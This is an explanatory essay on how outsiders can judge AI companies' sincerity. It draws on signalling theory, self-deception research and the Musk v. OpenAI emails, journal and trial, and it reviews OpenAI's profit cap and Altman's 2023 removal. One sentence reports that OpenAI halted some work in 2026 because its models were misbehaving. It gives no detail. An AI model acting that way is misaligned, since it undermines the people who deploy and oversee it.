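Cheap talk is a statement that doesn't leave the speaker worse off for making it, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer deciding whether to give a worker, Sally, a demanding job or an undemanding one, without knowing how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can simply ask her.

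Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work. Sally will say she is able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. An AI company's claim to be careful is closer to this second case, because a careless company also wants regulators, customers and recruits to think it careful.

Many real cases fall in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes such cases. In a simple version of its model, with invented numbers, a lab's carefulness lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The lab always wants a regulator to think it is 0.1 more careful than it is. Precise claims can't work, because the lab would add 0.1 if the regulator believed them, and 0.2 if the regulator subtracted 0.1.

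Two vague claims can still be informative, though. Labs below 0.3 say "fairly careful" and the rest say "very careful", so the regulator assumes the average of each group, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both averages, so it has no reason to prefer either claim. Labs below 0.3 do better with the lower claim, and labs above it do better with the higher one. If labs wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing even from these two claims.

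Talk can generally carry more information when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. This is a reason to give more weight to what founders write to each other than to what they tell the public, since colleagues who misinform each other will have trouble running a company. But founders also recruit and flatter one another, so private talk isn't perfectly reliable either.

Lying can also bring penalties. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and claims that the listener can verify at the other. Testimony under oath and the risk warnings in a share offering fall in between, because a false statement can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. Economists may also be too cynical about cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin take bargaining experiments to suggest that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

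### What an expensive act can show

A costly signal is an act that requires enough sacrifice that someone without the professed motive would probably not do it. The idea comes from Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how employers could learn about applicants from their degrees even if education taught nothing useful.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive workers *y* in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. The more productive workers will meet it if *y\** is below 2, and the less productive workers won't if *y\** is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore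 sorts the workers perfectly. If the requirement were 0.5, everyone would meet it, and if it were 3, nobody would.

Economists call an outcome a separating equilibrium when each type behaves differently. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver "learns nothing" from it (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*).

Spence's workers differ in what the signal costs them. Sincere and insincere companies may face the same cost and differ in what they get for it. Call the cost of an act *c*, the value of a good reputation to an insincere company *R*, and the value of the mission to a sincere one *M*. The act separates them when

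*R* < *c* < *M*

Suppose that a good reputation is worth $500 million to the insincere company and the mission is worth $2 billion to the sincere one. Both would make a $100 million gesture. Only the sincere company would give up $1 billion. (The sincere company may value its reputation too, in which case it would pay somewhat more than *M*.)

People who study companies' environmental claims use the same test. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts communication with acts such as closing a coal boiler, which a company can't do "through its communications team". For an AI company, comparable acts might be turning down a large contract or holding back a finished model.

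Spence also pointed out that people can signal without thinking of it that way. An engineer who resigns because she can't bear her job, and loses her shares as a result, gives outsiders evidence about her motives whether or not she means to.

### How far should each kind of evidence move us?

Bayes' rule shows how to update a belief when new evidence arrives, as in this example, where all the numbers are invented. Imagine 1,000 AI companies, half of them sincere. Publishing a mission statement takes little effort, so 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones do it. For simplicity, suppose all of these companies then get the chance to accept a large loss for the sake of the mission, and that 60% of the sincere ones and 15% of the insincere ones accept it.

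| Companies remaining | Sincere | Insincere | Share that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Published a mission statement | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| Also accepted the loss | 270 | 60 | 82% |

The mission statement is weak evidence of sincerity because nearly every company publishes one. Accepting the loss is much stronger evidence because sincere companies are four times as likely to do it. Among companies that published a statement and refused the loss, 180 are sincere and 340 are not, so belief in their sincerity should fall to 35%. For a company with no mission statement, it should fall to 33%, and in this example the absence of a statement is stronger evidence than its presence.

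When a company repeats its mission in ten speeches, the later speeches add little evidence of sincerity, because most companies willing to state a mission once are willing to repeat it.

The 82% depends heavily on the guess that only 15% of insincere companies would accept the loss. Spence noted that education may bring benefits besides a better wage, such as status, which also belong in the calculation. Similarly, a company that turns down a military contract may attract customers and talented recruits who dislike the military. If these benefits led 45% of insincere companies to accept the loss, an outsider's confidence that the company is sincere would rise only to 60%. Outsiders should therefore consider the net loss the company expected when it decided, since a sacrifice can turn out to be profitable by luck.

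### When the wrong company pays

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four kinds of signal according to when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only after breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
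| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of its systems |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost by behaving well | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Sunk costs can fail badly as a signal of sincerity when the stakes are high, even though they look like the most convincing kind because the money is already spent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a country that wants to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive country gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it also gets to exploit its advantage later. Any upfront cost high enough to deter the aggressive country therefore deters the restrained one too.

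Their reasoning also applies to companies. Suppose the government will close any lab it doesn't trust, and that staying open is worth $1 billion to a sincere lab and $11 billion to one that plans to abuse its power. If earning the government's trust costs $5 billion, only the lab that plans to abuse its power will pay. *R* is then larger than *M*, so no value of *c* can satisfy the earlier condition. This is probably the most serious weakness of costly signals in AI, where people on all sides expect the winners to gain enormous wealth or power.

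Patell and Guest describe two further problems. In a "type shift", motives change after the signal, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. A founder's sacrifice in 2016 is weak evidence of the motives of a chief financial officer who arrived in 2025. In a "power shift", the stakes outgrow the signal, so a penalty that looked crushing when a company made its promise is trivial by the time the company wants to break it.

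Costly signals may also put sincere companies out of business. Rosenstock notes that such signals "might be incompatible with competitive success", so the companies that survive several years of hard competition may be those that sacrificed least.

Broken promises are ambiguous too, because a sincere company may break one after learning something new. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would break a particular promise. Someone who was 82% confident in a company's sincerity should then drop to 69%, so the broken promise is real evidence of insincerity but doesn't settle the question. It helps to know whether the company said in advance what would change its mind, and whether its changes of mind ever cost it money. If every change permits something profitable, honest learning becomes a less plausible explanation.

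### People who convince themselves

A founder could pass most of these tests and still be wrong about their own motives. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because someone who believes a false claim doesn't have to hide anything.

Schwardmann and van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this in the laboratory. Participants did a difficult intellectual task, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. This half became privately more confident in their performance. According to *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), participants bet on their results, so anyone who faked confidence risked losing money. The researchers also manipulated confidence directly and found that greater confidence made people more persuasive,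 through both what they said and how they behaved.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a separate experiment. When participants could find out how well they had done, they searched in ways that brought them more flattering feedback.

Laboratory tasks are very different from running a company, but Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found a weaker version of the effect outside the laboratory. In *Self-Persuasion*, they studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign debaters a side at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in it. The shift persisted after an hour of hearing the other side, and also when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

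The head of an AI lab argues one side for years to investors, recruits and legislators, and may become extremely rich if they agree. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to measure how much this changes the person's own beliefs, but it would be surprising if it had no effect. Private messages are of little help here, because they can show that founders believed what they told the public and so weren't lying, but not whether the founders had deceived themselves.

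A belief is better evidence of sincerity if it predates the financial interest, as Dario Amodei's concern about AI seems to. But believing that AI is dangerous is different from believing that one's own company makes it less dangerous. Founders can hardly form the second belief before they have a company or a plan for one, and by then they have a reason to want it to be true.

### Companies in which nobody lies

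In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the policies society expects of them but keep them separate from their daily work. Researchers call this gap decoupling. *Crosswashing in Sustainable Investing* (2024) reviews a similar idea from research on greenwashing, that symbolic steps help companies ease outside pressure and stay legitimate.

The gap between a company's policy and its practice can be wide even when the policy is specific. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in the 1990s that many large American companies announced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them.

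A company's policies can be decoupled from its practice even when nobody is lying. The chair of a safety committee might believe in it completely, while product managers rarely hear from it and the chief executive assumes it is doing its job. To find out whether the committee matters, an outsider would ask what its budget is, whether it can stop a product, and whether it has ever done so. Even a committee that follows all its rules may not reduce the danger if it runs the wrong tests.

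Voting can also lead honest people to break a promise. Suppose three directors of an AI company have to decide whether to hold back a new model.

| | Is this model dangerous? | Should we hold back dangerous models? | So hold this one back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent and sincere, yet the company officially holds that it should hold back dangerous models and that this model is dangerous, and releases it anyway. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is one reason why asking what a company "really" believes can be a mistake, and why a company can be less trustworthy than any of the people who run it.

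### Why not ask about reliability instead?

People affected by an AI company's decisions may care less about its motives than about whether it will keep its word. *Technology Ethics in Action* similarly proposes judging ethics in the industry by who defines it and what effects it has in practice.

Patell and Guest's model supports this. In it, restrained and aggressive countries both keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Their rivals never learn which kind they are dealing with, and don't need to. But the penalty has to be likely. A company might gain $10 billion by breaking a rule that carries a $12 billion fine. If its chance of being caught is one in two, the expected fine is only $6 billion, so breaking the rule pays.

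Binding rules also help sincere companies, because a careless rival can no longer undercut them by skipping the same precautions.

Outside checks are also valuable because reputation isn't always enough to keep people honest. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market in which sellers can grade their own goods or pay someone else to certify them. Self-grading works for small sales because sellers don't want to risk their good name. Above a certain value, some bad sellers will take that risk, so buyers can no longer rely on self-grading, but outside certification can still separate good sellers from bad. The model assumes that bad sellers can't get certified. Real auditors are less dependable, as credit-rating agencies showed before the 2008 financial crisis. But if reputation isn't enough for valuable sales, it is unlikely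 to be enough for a technology that its makers say could endanger humanity.

Outsiders can already check some promises without knowing anything about motives. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns companies' pledges to the US government into a scoring guide. To get credit for safety evaluations, a company has to publish tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Tests for bias or offensive language aren't enough. For the pledge to "empower" trust and safety teams, the criterion is whether the company explicitly mentions such a team. An outsider can easily check that a team exists, but finding out whether it has any power is much harder. Companies that want to be believed should therefore make promises that outsiders can test.

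Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, asks developers to show that they and their systems are not a significant danger to third parties. This standard, which he proposes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, does not depend on developers' motives. He thinks it would benefit competitors as well as the public, because a company that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to skip its own.

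Motives still matter when the rules don't cover a situation, which happens often in AI. Nobody can write a rule today for every ability that a model might have in two years. Someone inside the company will have to decide what to do about an ambiguous test result and whether to tell anyone outside. A company that cares only about compliance will look for a reading of the rule that lets it carry on, while one that cares about the danger may report a problem that no rule requires it to. Companies also write their own voluntary policies and can usually rewrite them.

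Penalties work only while someone is strong enough to impose them. If a lab became too powerful for any government to punish, whether it kept its promises would depend mostly on the intentions of the people in charge. Anyone who thinks this could happen has good reason to care about motives now, and even more reason to prevent any lab from becoming that powerful.

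## What did OpenAI's founders say in private about their motives?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an unusual amount of what a lab's founders wrote to each other and to themselves. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Each side had to give the other its relevant emails, messages and notes, including Brockman's private journal, and each then published the parts that suited its case.

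The founders wanted money and control, and they also worried about what AI might do to the world. They saw that these motives might conflict and were more candid about it in private than in public. But none of the best-known documents suggests they thought the mission was nonsense.

### What was openness for?

The founders noticed early that money might distort their judgement. In June 2015, a month after he first suggested the project to Musk, Altman proposed giving researchers shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran. He wrote in a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which should remove some of the conflict. He also suggested five people to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder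 Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

In private, the founders treated their public announcement largely as a way to hire people. Brockman wanted it to appeal to researchers, or "at least the subset we want to hire". Musk sent Altman his draft about benefiting humanity and wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He also advised announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give, but the donations never came close to $1 billion.

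Founders can use a mission to attract staff and still believe in it, so this is less damning than it sounds. Musk's draft also told applicants that the pay would be low. On the day of the launch, Altman thought his recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he still wanted to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year because DeepMind was about to make them counteroffers.

Critics still quote an email exchange that began three weeks later, on 2 January 2016. An unnamed correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous, and sent him a link to Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, summarised the worry that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, openness helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of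 hardware to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In brackets, he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

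OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange that March to show that Musk had never thought the mission required giving away the most powerful AI. The main text of its post ended the quotation with an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment, but a note gave the whole email. Musk's lawyers argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. His "Yup" seems to conflict with the open-source condition.

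OpenAI didn't hide that its openness might be temporary. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether it was giving away all of its research. Brockman proposed to answer that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer, which gave the public the principled reason for openness but didn't mention the self-interested one, that it helped with hiring. The reason for future secrecy seems to have been a sincere worry about safety, which came partly from the rationalists.

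### Who would control a for-profit OpenAI?

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware would cost up to $10 billion. After a meeting that month, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August an OpenAI system beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. OpenAI (2024) published these messages in December 2024 to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself.

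Musk also wanted to run OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI.

Musk's plan for the board gave his block of shares four seats, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman one each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but the board would grow to about 16 people, and his four seats would then carry only 25% of the votes. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked the expansion that was supposed to dilute their power.

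Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and for neglecting the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

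Musk replied within minutes that he'd had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up.

The email is good evidence that the two men cared about who would control AGI, because sending it risked both the deal and their largest donor. But resisting Musk was also in their own interest. Brockman wrote in his journal that month that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things", their ability to choose and "the economics". Both motives favoured turning Musk down, so their refusal isn't evidence of which was stronger.

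Lawyers later fought over Musk's motives in these talks. His court filing quoted him as insisting on a call that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes from that call, in which he was working out how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of philanthropic company. He said it was vital to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The fuller notes reflect poorly on the filing, since Musk was planning the sort of change he later sued over, though he did say that the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

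On the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, and "friendly" AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term. The call was private, so this is better evidence of a sincere fear than anything in OpenAI's announcements. But Sutskever may have chosen words that would appeal to Musk, who had the same fear.

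### Brockman's journal

On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial. Her decision, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), quotes Brockman's journal at length. The table compares what the founders told Musk or Zilis with what Brockman wrote in his journal at the time. A "b-corp" here means a public benefit corporation.

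| Date | Told to Musk or Zilis | In Brockman's private notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Altman remains "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman would like to continue with it | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |
| 6 November 2017 | They want more results in the nonprofit, and to raise money there | "we truly want the b-corp" |
| Days later | | "it would be nice to be making the billions" |
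| January 2018 | OpenAI will "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" | |

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on the notes of 6 November, in which Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would be "a lie" if they were running a b-corp three months later. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said the judge's order confirmed that there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

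OpenAI's reading of this line is better. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff if they left. OpenAI says they never accepted. The next line of the notes begins "statement must be, right now we have these concerns", then mentions finding out how much money they could raise. Brockman was apparently working out what he could truthfully say, and he mentioned lying as a reason not to make the promise.

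He also wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company, Musk could "correctly" say that they had not been open about wanting to do it without him. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then convert, and that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a for-profit company. That may be true, but the word "correctly" is still hard to explain. Brockman seems to have thought that they were truthfully telling Musk they would try to raise money as a nonprofit, while leaving out what he most wanted to know.

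The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive, but did not find that he did. At that stage of a case, a judge has to interpret the evidence in the way that favours the side that wants a trial.

The same notes contain the best evidence of Brockman's scruples. After the meeting, he wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also recorded that Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong to kick Musk out and that they should try to make the nonprofit work. They had considered removing Musk from the board but didn't.

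Musk resigned from the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a year later. His supporters can say that Brockman then did what he himself had called morally bankrupt. OpenAI answers that Musk left by choice, encouraged the others to find their own way to raise billions, and received the proposed terms of the new arm in August 2018. That is a fair answer to Musk, but a charity doesn't belong to its largest donor. In his notes, Brockman treats the possible wrong as one against Musk and hardly mentions the public that the nonprofit existed to serve.

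OpenAI's long extracts from the journal do not include the line about $1 billion, which Brockman wrote as a question to himself. The question shows that he was thinking about becoming a billionaire while he helped to choose the structure of an organisation that had promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though it doesn't make him a fraud. Given this and the admission in "Honest Thoughts", it is very hard to believe that money played no part in the decision.

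According to the notes, Musk also told Brockman and Sutskever that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, and complained that "dustin", presumably Moskovitz, had donated but didn't "even show up personally". Musk took the absence as a sign of how little such donors cared, though Open Philanthropy had announced its $30 million grant only eight months earlier.

Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought OpenAI should keep it by trying to remain a nonprofit, working harder on safety, giving governments unbiased advice and being "perceived as" a group that served other researchers. The words "tool" and "perceived" sound like reputation management, but Brockman also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI shouldn't be willing to risk the world in a close race. He evidently thought that OpenAI had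 to behave well to be believed, and that being believed was useful. A person can hold both views honestly, but wanting to be believed gives him less reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft, which would invest $1 billion in OpenAI the following year, about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that the donors had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

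### On the witness stand

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk testified for three days and told jurors the case was very simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity" (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

Brockman defended his journal and testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Xu, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The emails are consistent with this if read literally. He had told Musk what he would like to do and what he would try to do, which is not a promise, though a donor could easily have taken it for one. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Brockman explained keeping Musk on the board by saying that removing him had felt right for the mission but wrong personally.

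By then Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, about thirty times the sum in his journal. A stake that large gave him a strong reason to remember his old notes charitably, but it doesn't show what he wanted in 2017, because early staff at successful companies often get rich whatever their motives.

Several witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him in 2023, described their doubts about his truthfulness, according to the news agency UNB. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that he had deceived senior leaders and caused distrust among them. She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because the company was in danger of falling apart.

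Murati's testimony is the more telling, since she had supported Altman's return. But an executive could mislead his deputies by telling each of them what they wanted to hear and still believe in the company's mission completely. The testimony mostly gives outsiders a reason to trust Altman's word less, including in his private emails.

OpenAI (2025) questioned Musk's motives too, calling him a frustrated competitor who was trying to slow down the market leader in a court motion before the trial. Under cross-examination, he agreed that his own company, xAI, had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. He had asked for any damages, up to $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself. But he had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and make OpenAI a nonprofit again, and winning would still have badly hurt a rival. The Philadelphia Inquirer's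 *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the trial had damaged both sides.

### A verdict about dates

Musk dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors therefore never had to decide whether anyone had lied to him. One remaining claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, meaning it had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose. The other was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves. The journal would have mattered most to the fraud claims, because fraud depends on what the speaker knew and intended.

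The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to reject its finding. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, along with a related one against Microsoft. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits.

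Musk had two years to sue for unjust enrichment from when he discovered the problem or should have discovered it. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he needed the jury to believe he had no good reason to suspect anything before August 2022. He said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

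OpenAI therefore won because Musk knew, or should have known, what it was doing. One would expect this outcome whether the founders had been fairly open with him or had wronged him without hiding it.

The judge came closest to ruling on the merits in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

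Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) was still reporting that his lawyers said they would appeal. OpenAI has since written that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, without naming the court. It probably means Gonzalez Rogers's own decision to accept the jury's finding. No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose.

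### What can documents chosen by lawyers show?

Most people know these documents through lines that one side picked to hurt the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest founder and a dishonest one each write 1,000 lines during a difficult negotiation, and that ten of the honest founder's lines sound terrible, compared with 100 of the dishonest founder's. If a hostile lawyer quotes ten terrible-sounding lines from each, the two founders look the same. Reading the surrounding text is the best protection against this, but OpenAI chose the longer extracts too.

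The documents are also a biased sample, because most of the famous ones come from a few months when the founders were negotiating about shares, board seats and fundraising. They therefore contain a lot about money and control. Notes from a week of safety research would give a different impression of the same people.

A statement is more credible when it hurts the side that published it. OpenAI released the email in which Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had driven their decisions. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's worry that taking the nonprofit would be wrong, which helped their case but also showed that the idea troubled his conscience. These two admissions support the charge that the founders had mixed motives and presented them as pure. They also count against the cruder charge that the founders wanted only money and knew it, because people who care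 only about money have little reason to scold themselves in private.

The record contains much less about Altman, who has run OpenAI since 2019, than about Brockman. Altman appears mainly in emails to a donor whose money he needed and in other people's notes. According to Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017, Altman said that his views on the company's structure were "weakly held" and that he mostly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be happy. Seven weeks earlier, the two had asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. His only reply in the published thread was that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

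## Have OpenAI and Google kept their promises about benefiting the world?

OpenAI and Google have dropped or weakened promises that became expensive to keep. OpenAI removed its limit on investors' profits, and it apparently never gave its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised. Google let DeepMind's promised ethics board lapse, and in 2025 it withdrew its pledge not to build AI weapons. But OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in 2026 because its models were misbehaving.

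The promise to benefit humanity is almost impossible to break, because any popular product benefits somebody. Google DeepMind has stronger evidence of benefit than popularity. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2022 the company published about 200 million predictions, free for anyone to use. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later shared in a Nobel Prize for the work. But a company can do a lot of good and still break its promises, so narrower promises are a better test of whether outsiders can rely on what it says.

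### A limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal form let it raise enough capital while serving its mission, so it had designed a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion.

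The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so the promise was mainly about what would happen if OpenAI became extremely rich.

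In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to build safe AGI before working out how to make a return. It had not committed to this plan, and departed from it fifteen months later when it started selling access to GPT-3.

*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that its profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on profits.

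That May, Altman had explained the decision to staff by saying that the cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make gigantic profits less likely, but investors would have had little reason to mind a cap that profits were never going to reach, and they evidently did mind. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to invest billions of dollars less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

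The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion in place of everything above the cap, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth around $135 billion, which puts the whole company's value at about $500 billion and the nonprofit's stake at about 26%.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion.

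| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example the nonprofit does better with shares until total returns reach about $1.35 trillion, and much worse after that. The table leaves out extra shares that the nonprofit will receive if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares would narrow the gap in the last row.

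Taylor presented the exchange as a way to give the nonprofit major resources "before AGI arrives". That aim is reasonable, since money for medical or safety research may do more good now than in 20 years. But OpenAI had designed the cap for the case in the last row, where AGI makes its owners extremely rich, and in that case most of the money would now go to shareholders.

### Why did the board remove Altman?

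The other half of the 2019 promise was that the nonprofit would control the company. The board tried to use that control on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 with little explanation, many people attributed the decision to effective altruism because two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to it. Toner also reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She was correct under the documents investors had signed in 2019, in which they agreed that they could lose all their money for the sake of the mission, but her remark sounded like fanaticism to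 outsiders.

Later evidence fits the board's own explanation better. Sutskever, who had no known role in the movement, had written a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. In 2024 Toner said that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Witnesses at the Musk trial repeated some of these complaints under oath.

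Toner's brief on costly signals also played a part. She and her co-authors had compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Altman complained to her that the brief damaged the company. She says he then misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

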